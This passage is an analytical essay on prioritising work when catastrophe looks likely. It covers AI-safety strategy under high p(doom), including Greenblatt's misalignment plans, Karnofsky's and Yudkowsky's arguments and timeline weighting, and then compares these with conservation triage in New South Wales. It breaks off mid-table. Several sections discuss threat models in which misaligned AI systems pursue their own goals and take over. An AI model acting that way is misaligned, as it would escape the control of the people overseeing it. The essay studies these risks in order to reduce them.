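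Nobody knows whether the remaining risk would be low after the AI transition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says it is unclear whether advanced AI would raise or lower the other risks, but that the risk from misaligned AI is several orders of magnitude larger. Natural dangers alone would leave humanity an expected lifespan of at least a few hundred thousand years, and nuclear and biological weapons might shorten it by a factor of ten or a hundred. Starting from 300,000 years, that leaves 30 to 300 centuries. Raising the chance of surviving the AI transition by one percentage point would then be worth 0.3 to 3 centuries of human life. If humanity instead faced the 88.4% risk from the two-world example in every century, the same increase would be worth about 0.011 centuries.

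Those values are large but not astronomical. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) reaches astronomical values by assuming a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable at all and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity first. Together these divide the value of preventing extinction by only 100, which hardly matters if the future could hold 10^52 people. A commenter objected that the case now needs extra assumptions, including that AI can remove almost every other risk if people use it well. People who expect an AI catastrophe already believe that AI will be extremely powerful, but they still need a reason to think that whoever controls it would use it to keep everyone safe permanently.

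### Dividing money among dangers

Elga and colleagues ask how to divide a fixed budget among several independent dangers when humanity must survive all of them. Because the dangers are independent, the overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its overall chance is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the overall chance to 3.6% (0.09 × 0.40), while raising the 40% to 80% increases it to 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80). Gaining five percentage points on the worse danger therefore helps more than gaining forty on the other, because it multiplies the overall chance by 2.25 rather than by 2.

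In one model, the chance of surviving a danger rises in proportion to the money spent on it. If s is the current chance and a is the gain per unit of money, called addressability, the next unit multiplies the overall chance of survival by 1 + a/s. That unit should therefore go to the danger with the highest a/s. Spending on a danger raises s and so lowers this ratio. The best plan is to spend on the danger with the highest ratio until it falls to the level of the next highest, then divide spending between the two so that their ratios stay equal.

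Suppose the whole budget is $100 million, enough to buy either of the improvements in the example. With the whole budget as the unit of spending, the ratios are 0.04/0.05, or 0.8, for the worse danger and 0.40/0.40, or 1, for the other. The best plan spends $60 million on the worse danger and $40 million on the other, which raises the chances to 7% and 56% and the overall chance to 3.92%. An even split is almost as good, at 3.90%, but it does much worse when the ratios are far apart. If the whole budget would raise one danger's chance from 4% to 24% or another's from 80% to 90%, spending everything on the first gives 19.2% overall, while an even split gives 11.9%.

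To test whether people's intuitions follow this rule, Elga and colleagues asked 783 Americans to imagine running an organisation that works on existential risk. In each of six problems, participants divided $100 million among three possible disasters, knowing how likely each one was and how much spending would reduce that likelihood. On average they spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured this by entropy, which is 0 when one disaster gets all the money and about 1.10 when the three get equal shares. Participants averaged 1.03, while the best plans averaged 0.83.

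The participants gave more money to dangers that spending would reduce more, but they responded much less to low chances of survival. In a simple model that the researchers fitted to the choices, the weight on survival chances was 0.97, whereas a weight of 3.63 would have matched the best plans. The weight on addressability was 2.39, much closer to the ideal 2.98.

A second experiment tested whether a clearer presentation would help. The researchers told 797 new participants how far spending would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another 492 got the same information plus the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which nearly gives the answer. Both groups made the same mistakes, and their allocations correlated at 0.83 and 0.90 with those in the first experiment. The factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw them failed an attention check,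 compared with about a third of the others.

All 2,072 participants were members of the public, and the problems were abstract, so experienced grantmakers might do better. Real spending also tends to have diminishing returns, which makes the best split more even than it is in the model. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall risk, so that they don't have to combine the separate risks by intuition.

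### Why the two results agree

The value of a project that reduces one danger is how much it raises the chance of surviving that danger, times the chance of surviving the others, times the value of the future that follows. Elga and colleagues compare dangers that threaten the same future, so its value cancels out of the comparison. Thorstad holds the size of the risk reduction fixed and asks how much future it protects.

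Suppose a researcher puts the chance of surviving AI at 11.6% and the chance of surviving everything else this century at 95%. Raising the first chance by one percentage point adds 0.95 points to overall survival, while raising the second by one point adds 0.116. The researcher should work on AI unless gaining a point there takes more than about eight times the resources. If later centuries will also be very dangerous, both kinds of work lose value in the same proportion, and AI keeps its eightfold advantage per point. But the value of either kind of work relative to helping people who are alive now may change.

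Multiplying the chances of survival is right when humanity must survive several dangers, but wrong when there are several ways to survive the same danger. Suppose either a treaty or a technical solution would be enough to avert an AI catastrophe, with independent chances of 30% and 5%. Raising the treaty's chance by one percentage point adds only 0.95 points to the chance of averting catastrophe, because it helps only if the technical work fails. Raising the technical solution's chance by one point adds 0.70, because it helps only if the treaty fails. The next unit of effort is therefore better spent on the treaty, the more promising route, if a point takes the same effort to gain on each.

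### Survival and the quality of the future

A future in which humanity survives could still be much worse than it might have been. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, therefore splits the value of an action into two parts. If P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the average value of the future when humanity avoids it, an action that changes them from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ is worth

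(P₁ − P₀)·K₀ + P₁·(K₁ − K₀).

The term before the plus sign is the value gained by making survival more likely, and the term after it is the value gained by making the future better if humanity survives. In Forethought's example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but permanently make the future 5% less valuable. This would lower the expected value from 99% of a full future to 95%.

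A pessimist could reasonably accept a similar trade-off. If accepting the same 5% loss raised the chance of survival from 11.6% to 12.6%, the expected value would rise from 11.6% to 0.126 × 0.95, or 12.0%. The loss matters only if humanity survives, which a pessimist thinks unlikely.

The same reasoning makes work on the quality of the future less valuable to a pessimist, though perhaps by less than one might expect. In the forum discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), Fin Moorhouse compares someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. If the work is equally tractable for both, the pessimist should consider preventing takeover 60 times as important as the optimist does. But the pessimist should still value other work about 0.4 times as highly (40/99), because the pessimist sees a 40% chance that it will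 matter and the optimist sees a 99% chance.

The factor of 60 applies if a given effort removes the same share of the risk for both people. If the effort instead shifts the log odds by the same amount for both, the factor is about 24. The 0.4 is the same in either case, because it depends only on how likely humanity is to avoid takeover.

For the researcher who gives humanity an 11.6% chance of survival, a project that would make the future 1% better if humanity survives is worth as much as adding 0.116 percentage points to the chance of survival. Many survival projects will achieve less than that. But it is hard to find anything that would improve the whole future by 1%, and estimates of such improvements are at least as speculative as estimates of effects on survival.

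Greg Colbourn puts the chance of takeover at about 90%. He replied to Moorhouse that the factor of 0.4 then falls to 0.1, and that even 0.1 is too generous. Colbourn thinks the only practical way to survive is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which would make most work on how to live with it redundant. On that view, plans for dividing up space or granting rights to digital minds can wait. But a worldwide ban would need an authority strong enough to enforce it, and a badly designed ban could do the kind of permanent damage that Forethought describes. Someone who shares Colbourn's view could still work on the terms of the ban, for example by adding a clause that requires governments to renew it at fixed intervals.

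## Deciding which possible futures to plan for

Colbourn sets aside most plans for living with superintelligence because he thinks humanity has little chance of surviving its arrival. Many pessimists reason in a similar way when choosing between projects. They ignore futures in which humanity is lost whatever people do, because their choice would make no difference there. The argument is sound, but people who use it often forget how unlikely the futures they plan for are, or treat a future as lost when it is only very bad.

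### Weighting each future by the difference an action makes

Write P(w) for the probability of a possible future w, and S(a, w) for humanity's chance of survival in that future if someone takes action a. The gain from choosing action a rather than action b is

Σ P(w) × [S(a, w) − S(b, w)],

where Σ means adding up the terms for all the futures. A future in which both actions leave the same chance of survival contributes zero. Hopeless futures therefore drop out, and so do futures that will go well regardless. A future in which the action does harm contributes a negative amount and has to stay in.

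In the two-world example, suppose one project would add three percentage points to the chance of survival in the easier world and nothing in the hard one, while another would add one point in both. A researcher who plans only for the easier world will choose the first project. But the researcher thinks that world is only 20% likely, so the first project adds 0.6 points to the overall chance of survival and the second adds 1. If the first project also lowered the chance of survival in the hard world from 2% to 1%, that would subtract 0.8 points overall and make the project worse than doing nothing.

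A related shortcut is to plan for the futures in which humanity succeeds. *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, a question posted to two online forums, gives a 70% chance that AI more powerful than human civilisation will arrive within 20 years, yet bases its AI safety strategy on a future of about 30 years, because people who succeed in building aligned AI (AI that pursues the goals its makers intend) will probably have secured extra time first. The post still treats the work as urgent, because somebody has to secure that time. Anyone who started a 25-year project because of the 30-year figure would be relying on other people to do so.

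One reply to *When you plan according to your AI timelines* points out that this shortcut gives most weight to the safest futures, which need the least help. It proposes weighting each arrival date by its probability times p(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival and p(1 − p) also measures movability. For three equally likely futures with survival chances of 1%, 50% and 99%, the shortcut gives the safest one 66% of the weight, because that is the chance humanity was in it if humanity survives. Weighting by p(1 − p) gives 93% to the middle future, where effort matters most, as a vote does in a close election.

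The shortcut causes less error for a pessimist, because when p is small, 1 − p is close to 1 and p(1 − p) is nearly the same as p. In the two-world example, planning for success puts 86% of the weight on the easier world, while weighting by movability puts 76% there.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* draws a practical rule from the same curve. People whose p(doom) is below 50% should aim at futures worse than they expect, and those above 50% should aim at better ones. An optimist and a pessimist may therefore prepare for much the same future. The rule is only a rough guide, because which futures matter most also depends on the project. For example, a treaty campaign makes the most difference in futures where governments are undecided, and a technical project makes the most difference in futures where a method almost works.

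### Yudkowsky's case against convenient assumptions

Yudkowsky objects to a common version of conditional planning, in which someone proposes a clever scheme that probably can't work. They argue that everyone should act as if it will work, because if it doesn't, humanity is dead anyway.

Yudkowsky argues that people who reason like this seldom stop at one assumption. Each time they meet another discouraging fact, they say that they may as well assume it is false, and they don't count how many assumptions they have made. Five independent assumptions with a 50% chance each have a 3% chance of all being true. He adds that if expected value ever justified staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it only once.

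A plan that depends on all five assumptions may still be worth pursuing, but a planner has to write them down to work out whether it is. If the plan would add ten percentage points to the chance of survival when all five hold, and the chance of that is about 3%, it is worth about 0.3 points, which may be more than the alternatives offer. One assumption holding may also make the others more likely. If the first has a 50% chance, and each of the others has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 20%.

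Yudkowsky's other main objection is that some lucky surprise is much likelier than the particular one a given scheme needs. He expects that if humanity survives, something will have turned out easier than anyone predicted, and people who had kept an accurate picture of the situation will have been ready to take advantage of it. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), he had already said that he saw no way out through hard work alone and suggested preparing for an unknown miracle.

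There might be ten lucky breaks, each with a 1% chance, of which at most one will happen. A plan built for one of them might add ten percentage points to the chance of survival if that break happens, which raises the overall chance by 0.1 points. General preparation, such as training researchers or keeping money in reserve, might add only three points after any break, but there is a 10% chance that one of the breaks will happen, so it raises the overall chance by 0.3 points. This advantage depends on general preparation helping after most of the breaks. If it added less than one point after each, the specialised plan would be better.

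Yudkowsky also discounts heavily for optimism. In an untested field like this one, he says, a scheme that looks 40% likely to work has no real chance, and even one that seems to him certain to work might have a 50% chance. These figures are his judgement, and taking them literally would mean dropping nearly every project on a pessimist's list. The discount matters when comparing projects because elaborate, untested schemes probably deserve a larger one than simple schemes. If it shrank every project's benefit in the same proportion, their ranking would not change.

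Finally, Yudkowsky warns that people who dismiss objections with "we're all doomed anyway" tend to dismiss warnings about harm too, which is especially dangerous with high-variance schemes. All these objections are compatible with weighting futures by probability and impact, because they are about how people misuse the method. Yudkowsky says that a careful expected-value calculation leads to the same advice.

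### Outs and necessary steps

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts most of Yudkowsky's strategy but prefers a different way of thinking about it. In card games, an out is an unlikely event that would let a losing player win. A Magic: The Gathering player who is far behind and plays to limit the damage will usually lose. A good player works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one will come, while knowing that it probably won't.

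Someone who knows of no outs should start by looking for some, such as new technical strategies, exceptionally talented people, or policies that would buy time. Ladish concedes that his approach could encourage people to rely on comfortable improbabilities, which he distinguishes from things that must work for humanity to avoid extinction. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others will probably not come together in time.

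Suppose survival requires enough time, a working technique and companies willing to use it, with independent chances of 20%, 30% and 50%. The overall chance is 3%. Work that raised the chance of getting enough time from 20% to 30% would add 1.5 percentage points, though the chance of failure would still be 95.5%. Someone can do this work without believing that the technique will be ready.

In the weighted sum, the chance of a step that humanity cannot survive without multiplies the benefit of every project except those that make the step more likely. People comparing projects on other steps can therefore leave it out without changing the ranking. A comfortable improbability multiplies only the benefit of the plan that relies on it, so leaving it out makes that plan look too good compared with its rivals. To tell the two apart, one can ask whether humanity might survive if the assumption were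 false. For example, a researcher developing ways to detect deception in AI systems might assume that companies will stop voluntarily when the tests give a warning. But governments might force them to stop instead, so the assumption isn't necessary and its probability has to stay in the calculation.

A plan that depends on many steps is weak even when each step is likely to succeed. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for the safety plan Google published in April 2025 to work. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold 43% of the time. If one of them had only a 50% chance, the figure would fall to 24%. Adding an independent alternative to that weak step, also with a 50% chance, would raise it to 36%. People who expect most plans to fail may therefore do more good by adding an alternative to the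 weakest step than by improving a step that is already strong.

Commenters on Ladish's essay replied that card players can often work out all their outs, but nobody can do this for AI. An apparent out may not be one, and people may have thought of only a small share of the outs that exist. Someone playing to the outs they know could ruin others they haven't noticed. For example, suppose humanity has a 5% chance of surviving by routes that nobody has identified. A drastic plan that adds 0.5 percentage points through a known route but cuts that 5% to 4% lowers the overall chance of survival.

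One commenter noted that a player's out may simply be that the next few turns go less badly than expected, in which case ordinary sensible play usually beats any special plan. The commenter added that if the advice amounts to learning more about the game, people should stop talking about outs. A defender of the idea admitted to knowing of no outs but was working on things that an out would probably require. That position is reasonable, and it relies more on identifying necessary steps than on finding an out.

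### When ordinary effort and luck might be enough

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much has to go right. In 2023 he argued that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align, and companies could then use large numbers of them to do safety research and guard against dangerous systems. Karnofsky called his account speculative and said he meant it to encourage more effort, since he thought many outcomes were still possible.

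Karnofsky lists three common objections: AI may become far more powerful very quickly, systems of human ability may already have dangerous goals, and a few hostile systems may be able to defeat many friendly ones. He finds each less than 50% likely, but together they could still make catastrophe likely. If any one of them would be enough to doom humanity, and each independently has a 40% chance of being right, the chance that all three are wrong is only about 22%. That is still above his 10%, but it is compatible with expecting catastrophe.

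Some of his evidence is now out of date. In 2023 he was reassured that developers trained the best models mostly to predict human text, with little reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results. He guessed that this would get worse, and companies have since used reinforcement learning much more. His general argument depends less on such details. Successful human efforts often look chaotic from close up, he says, citing the eradication of smallpox.

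Karnofsky's view also changes which projects look useful. People who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to favour buying time and supporting brilliant researchers. Karnofsky adds less glamorous work, such as securing AI systems against theft, setting safety standards and building a good reputation with regulators. He prefers a "playbook" of measures that each help even if people neglect the others. The measure he calls riskiest is supporting a successful and careful AI company, and he discloses a conflict of interest here because his wife is president of Anthropic.

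A pessimist can use this argument without accepting it. In the two-world example, most of the expected gain from a general improvement in the odds comes from the easier world. A researcher who gives Karnofsky's picture a 20% chance of being right would treat it as that easier world. Yudkowsky's objection applies only if the researcher starts to treat the 20% as 100%.

### Greenblatt's five plans

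*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts futures by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are willing to do about the danger that AI systems pursue their own goals. A fifth plan, E, covers futures in which they do almost nothing.

| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years of heavy investment while AI advances slowly |
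| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading AI company | The company's lead of 2 to 9 months over its rivals |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | A limited share of the company's computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt gives each plan a probability and a risk of AI takeover, which rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He concludes that people should mainly try to improve the outcome under Plans C and D. This makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

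Plans C and D are worth concentrating on because they leave a lot of risk to remove and include people in a position to use new safety methods. Going by p(1 − p) alone, a given shift in the log odds would reduce risk almost three times as much under Plan E as under Plan A. But under Plan E hardly anyone at the companies would use a new safety method, so developing one would barely shift the odds. Under Plan A people would use it, but ten years of cooperation would already have removed most of the danger, and such cooperation is hard to achieve.

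A campaign to increase political will instead changes how likely each future is. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the overall risk of takeover by 0.68 points. Someone who gave Plan E a one in five chance would have to reduce the risk within it by 3.4 points to achieve the same cut. Even a large campaign might not move a full point of probability from Plan E to Plan A. Smaller steps, such as persuading a company to go from Plan D to Plan C, are probably easier, but each one reduces the risk by less.

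Greenblatt's conclusion also depends on his risk estimates. He gives humanity a one in four chance of avoiding takeover even under Plan E. Someone who thinks that no company could make AI safe with a few months' lead would expect little from work on Plans C and D. Colbourn thinks survival requires stopping superintelligence altogether, so he thinks effort should go towards something like Plan A even if it is much less likely. To settle that disagreement, people would need to agree on both how hard the technical problem is and how governments will behave.

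### Planning for different arrival dates

People also have to plan without knowing when advanced AI will arrive. In one simple exercise, newcomers to AI safety write down several possible arrival dates and how likely they think each one is. For each date, they write down the plan they would follow if they were certain of it and how much that plan would lower p(doom). They then multiply each plan's effect by the probability they gave its date and work towards the plan with the highest result.

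The exercise makes people think about whether they could contribute anything in the future they fear most. But it counts each plan's benefits only for the date the plan was made for. In the invented example below, gains are measured in microdooms, each equal to a one-in-a-million chance of averting catastrophe.

| Plan | AI arrives in 2027 (30% credence) | 2035 (50%) | 2045 (20%) | Weighted total |
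|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start research now | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Take a doctorate first | 0 | 12 | 8 | 7.6 |
| Found an organisation | −2 | 5 | 20 | 5.9 |

These plans would score 3, 6 and 4 in the exercise, so the doctorate would be the recommended choice. But starting research now, which is useful whenever AI arrives, has the best total effect over all three dates. The organisation does harm in 2027 because it takes experienced people away from urgent work.

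Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that almost everyone should spread their credence over a wide range of dates. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario and is known for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His forecast implied a 28% chance that it would happen during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 37% after that. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it was the most likely term, would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

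Slow projects can therefore be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an impact, and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving within that time. The book would then keep about 80% of the value it would have if it were certain to have those five years. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for early arrival. But such plans should rely less on the details of today's politics and companies, which could be very different by 2035.

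A commenter on *Broad Timelines* thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. They see a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, which would leave Ord's book with only about half its value. They also expect that work aimed at early dates will more often be useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late dates will be if AI comes early. If that is right, plans like the first one in the table are favoured.

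The commenter also claims that riskier futures usually offer more leverage, but a pessimist has less reason to rely on this. The value of p(1 − p) rises from 0.09 to 0.21 as the risk of catastrophe goes from 10% to 30%, but falls from 0.16 to about 0.05 as the risk goes from 80% to 95%. Someone who expects early arrival to be almost hopeless should therefore give it less weight than its probability alone would justify, unless their work would move the log odds much further in that case.

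Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that the value of preventing takeover depends on how good the resulting future would be, which may vary with AI's arrival date. Two of its researchers estimated the chance of a near-best future, given no takeover, if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. One estimated 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, though the probabilities this researcher multiplied for 2045 give 0.16. The other estimated 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both thought a few people were more likely to seize control if automation came early, and authoritarian governments were more likely to gain a large share of the future if it came late.

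On these estimates, removing one percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 future is worth as much as removing about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 future. If we also account for how likely each date is, using the credences in the table, a plan for 2027 would need to remove roughly 2.1 to 2.6 times as much risk as a plan for 2035 to be equally good.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass the 1.3 to 1.5 threshold, because skilled people will be scarce if AI comes soon. Funders probably won't, because it is hard to spend large sums usefully in a year or two. Forethought suggests they focus on AI arriving nearer 2035. For work on improving the future if humanity avoids takeover, it tentatively favours focusing on AI arriving around 2045, because it expects humanity to have a better chance of avoiding takeover then.

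The researchers warn that they could easily have reached a different order on another day. Their estimates also favor different plans in the table. Starting research now stays just ahead of the doctorate when the gains are multiplied by one researcher's values, but falls behind it with the other's. When two plans are this close, a person's own aptitude for research is a better guide than another attempt to estimate the value of the future in 2045.

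## How conservation biologists rank projects when many species will be lost

Conservation biologists also have to choose between projects in a field that expects heavy losses. The Audit Office of NSW's *Threatened species and ecological communities* (2024) cites an estimate that half of the officially threatened species in New South Wales, Australia, will probably die out within a century unless people manage them effectively. The state doesn't have the money to manage them all. To guide its spending from 2016 to 2021, it ranked many of them with a formula first used by New Zealand's government. Both governments have published enough to show what ranking can and can't do.

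### From patients to species

Triage originally meant sorting patients in a medical emergency with too few doctors, so that the doctors could concentrate on people whose survival depended on treatment rather than those who would recover without it or die despite it. Conservationists use the word more broadly, for allocating scarce resources by expected gain per unit of cost, which can mean leaving the worst cases without help.

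*Environmental triage*, a blog post by the economist David Pannell, explains why medical triage is an imperfect model for conservation. Triage treats all patients as equally valuable, while some species and habitats matter more than others. Conservationists also plan much further ahead, and sometimes aim only to stop a decline. Sorting species into three groups, as in medical triage, is therefore too crude, and conservationists have developed numerical scores instead.

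Scoring projects could make a large difference. Pannell cites a study of 7,000 possible Australian projects, in which the best 5% offered about 330 times as much environmental value for money as the median project. Part of that gap is probably error, since projects with overestimated benefits or underestimated costs are more likely to land in the top 5%. But even if the true ratio were a tenth as large, the best projects would still offer about 33 times as much value for money as the median.

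### The Project Prioritization Protocol

Liana Joseph, Richard Maloney and Hugh Possingham published the Project Prioritization Protocol in 2009. It gives each species' project a score:

priority = (weight × gain × chance of success) / cost.

Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment*, describe how New South Wales applied it:

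1. Define the goal. The state wanted as many threatened species as possible to be secure in the wild for 100 years. A species counts as secure if it has a 95% chance of still having a viable population at the end of that time.
2. List the species. Officials left out species that were too poorly known to plan for, needed no help yet, ranged too widely to protect at particular sites or lived mostly in other states. That left 368, of which 312 were plants.
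3. Specify a project for each species. Small panels, drawing on 262 experts in all, chose the fewest sites and actions that would meet the goal.
4. Estimate the cost of every action over 50 years, including staff time. Totals ran from about $17,000 to $23.5 million.
5. Estimate the gain, which is the species' chance of having a viable population with the project minus its chance without it. Nearly all the projects aimed for 95%, so the gain depended mainly on the chance without help. The experts started from 90% for vulnerable species, 30% for endangered ones and 5% for critically endangered ones, and could revise these figures.
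6. Estimate the chance of success. For each action, experts judged whether managers could carry it out, whether it would then control the threat, and whether the species would respond. Officials multiplied these chances together for all the actions in a project.
7. Weight the species. New Zealand gives extra weight to species with few close relatives, while New South Wales weighted them all equally.
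8. Rank the projects by score. In its simplest form, the protocol then funds down the list until the money runs out. New South Wales used the ranking as only one guide to funding, because following it strictly could end projects that had built up local support or years of useful data.

The invented example below uses the starting figures from New South Wales and equal weights.

| Species | Chance without the project | Gain | Chance of success | Cost | Expected gain per $1 million |
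|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchid (endangered) | 30% | 0.65 | 80% | $0.5 million | 1.04 |
| Shrub (vulnerable) | 90% | 0.05 | 95% | $0.1 million | 0.48 |
| Frog (endangered) | 30% | 0.65 | 60% | $2 million | 0.20 |
| Parrot (critically endangered) | 5% | 0.90 | 30% | $3 million | 0.09 |

The parrot is in the most danger and has the most to gain, but it ranks last because its project is expensive and will probably fail. A funder with $3 million who ranked by danger alone would spend it all on the parrot and save an expected 0.27 species. Funding the other three projects would cost $2.6 million and save an expected 0.96 species.

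Weighting species differently can change the ranking. If the parrot counted for as much as three ordinary species, its score would rise to 0.27 and overtake the frog's. But funding it would still use up the whole budget, for a weighted gain of 0.81 against 0.96 from the other three. Funding projects strictly in order of score can therefore produce a smaller total gain when single projects take up much of the budget. *Effect of risk aversion on prioritizing conservation projects* (Tulloch, Maloney and colleagues, 2015) avoids this by choosing the affordable set of projects with the highest total gain.

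Multiplying together each action's chance of success lowers the estimate for long plans, as it did with Google's eight-condition safety plan. The result is too low if some actions are backups for others. In New South Wales, the estimates ranged from about one in 80,000 to certainty, with an average of 27%.

### What ranking gains on paper

The protocol's first test compared it with simpler rules on 32 New Zealand projects. Rankings based on a species' value or threat level led to fewer managed species than rankings that took account of cost and the chance of success. The protocol could fund 16 projects when it weighted species equally, but only 11 when it favoured more valuable species.

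The New South Wales estimates show why cost matters so much. Managing the 100 highest-ranked species would cost about $483,000 a year, the first 300 about $4.9 million, and all 368 about $9.8 million. The last 68 species would therefore take half the money and cost roughly 15 times as much per species as the first 100. These figures count funded projects, many of which would fail.

A simpler method drops the guesses about benefit and success. *Priorities and paradigms* (Briggs 2009) sets both to one for every species in an example from the same state, so only the cost of each recovery affects the ranking. In the invented table, this method would rank the shrub first, although its project adds less than a twentieth of a species.

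Ranking projects by the most common threat has a similar weakness, because a funder who starts with the most widespread problem may get little for the money unless one action helps many species at once. *Threats, Costs, and Probability of Success* (Butt, Rosner-Katz and colleagues, 2020) found that invasive species were the most common threat in New Zealand and among the most common in New South Wales, and were on average the most expensive threat to manage in both places.

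Tulloch and colleagues asked what happens when funders dislike failure. They used estimates for 700 New Zealand species and 8,303 management actions, with a budget of NZ$30 million a year. One cautious rule refuses any project whose chance of success is below a set minimum. The other marks down uncertain projects without banning them, replacing a chance of success S with

S − αS(1 − S),

where α runs from 0 for a funder who doesn't mind risk to 1 for the most cautious. At α = 1 this equals S², so a 90% chance counts as 81% and a 50% chance as only 25%.

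| Minimum chance of success, or α | Species managed with a minimum | Species managed with a markdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 50% | 242 | 283 |
| 90% | 128 | 273 |
| 100% | 80 | 267 |

A funder who insists on certainty gets 80 successes. One who ignores risk manages 300 species with an average 61% chance of success, so about 183 projects should work. The strictest markdown gives about 187 successes, but Tulloch and colleagues found that it left slightly fewer species safe from extinction, because more of the money went to species that had less to gain.

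All these comparisons use the same expert estimates to choose the projects and to judge the results, so a rule designed to maximise expected gain will do well. The comparisons show how much other rules would lose if the estimates were right. Checking the estimates would require records of what happened to the species.

### Whether the funded species did better

The New South Wales environment department's *Saving our Species program review 2016–21* (NSW DCCEEW, 2024) reports that the number of threatened species and ecological communities under effective management rose from 95 to 398 in five years. It rates 253 of the 282 site-specific projects, the kind the protocol ranked, as on track in 2020–21.

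Better ranking does not explain all of the increase, because funding also rose. The state committed about $8 million to the programme for the four years to mid-2016 and $100 million for the next five. Only about a quarter of the $100 million went to the species that the protocol ranked. Another 9% went to "iconic" species such as the koala, which had the highest priority because of their social or cultural importance.

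The Audit Office of NSW also found that a species could be rated "on track" without evidence that its population was meeting its target. For 2022–23 the department reported that 85% of the species it assessed were on track, including some that lacked population data and had missed their targets for controlling threats. Without those species the figure was 72%, and monitoring had confirmed that populations met their targets for only 34%. The department rated the coastal emu as on track for four years, although estimates in 2023 suggested that its population was still declining.

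The auditors could not compare funded species with unfunded ones. In 2022–23 the programme did nothing for 69% of the state's threatened species and communities, not even monitoring. If a neglected species recovered unaided, or died out when a cheap project could have saved it, officials might never learn they had ranked it wrongly. The department has since replaced the protocol with other ranking tools, so later results will be even weaker evidence of how well the protocol worked.

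Studies of conservation as a whole usually estimate what would have happened without it, because experiments are slow and expensive. *A global indicator of species recovery* does this for a sample of species. On a scale where 100% means full recovery, the sample's score fell from 64% in 1950 to 45% in 2020, but would have fallen to an estimated 30% without conservation. Work can therefore be useful even in a field where outcomes are getting worse. However, the 30% is an inference, and it covers all conservation work, regardless of how people chose the projects.

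### Objections to conservation triage

Some conservationists object that triage accepts extinctions that people could prevent. In the comments on Pannell's post, an ecological restoration worker accused researchers of turning extinction into a bureaucratic procedure and predicted that governments and industry would exploit it. Pannell replied that governments already leave most threatened species unprotected without admitting which ones. Possingham, one of the protocol's creators, added that triage means choosing, which everyone does all the time.

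Their reply shows that refusing to rank species would not save them, but it doesn't excuse whoever set the budget. The low rank of the parrot in the table is a reason to spend the existing $3 million elsewhere. It doesn't justify letting the parrot die if a government could easily afford to save it.

The way people discuss a conservation budget may also affect its size. Critics fear that ranking projects to fit an inadequate budget makes the shortage seem acceptable, when protest might end it. Pannell Discussions predicts that ranking will instead help increase funding, because naming the species that will be let go should cause more outrage than pretending to protect everything, and because treasury officials are more likely to trust a programme when they can see what its money achieves.

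New South Wales offers some support for both sides. Brazill-Boast and colleagues treat the $100 million as evidence that objective ranking appeals to politicians. But in 2021 the government cut funding for the next five years to $75 million, although the department had asked for more. Officials then lowered their target for species under effective management from 440 to 230, and in 2022–23 the programme met its targets for the first time. The lower targets made the programme look successful despite the cut. Ranking may have helped to win the $100 million, but it didn't prevent the cut.

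The protocol also relies on guesses. The New South Wales experts usually discussed their estimates as a group, so confident members could sway the others. To test how much errors would matter, the researchers recalculated the ranking 10,500 times, varying each estimate of benefit and success by between 0.05 and 0.2, depending on the experts' confidence, and most costs by 30%. The average project's rank was uncertain by about 60 places out of 368, so they sorted the projects into five bands. Projects near the top or bottom moved much less than those in the middle. The researchers chose the margins of error, so the true uncertainty could be greater. Still, ranking species by danger alone also relies on a guess, because it treats every project as equally likely to work.

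Low estimates of success may cause the failures they predict. If experts think a species is doomed, nobody pays to save it, and its extinction seems to prove them right. In the 1970s one conservationist suggested abandoning the Mauritius kestrel, a small falcon, to its "all-but inevitable fate". Only four wild birds remained in 1974. After people controlled predators, provided food and nest boxes, and moved birds and eggs, the population grew to several hundred, though by 2021 it had fallen back below 250.

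In *Inevitable fates*, Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026) checked whether such recoveries are rare by studying 141 bird and mammal species that had fallen below 50 wild individuals at some point since 1950.

| | Species | Recovered to at least 100 | Went extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct conservation action | 51 | 31 (61%) | 6 (12%) |
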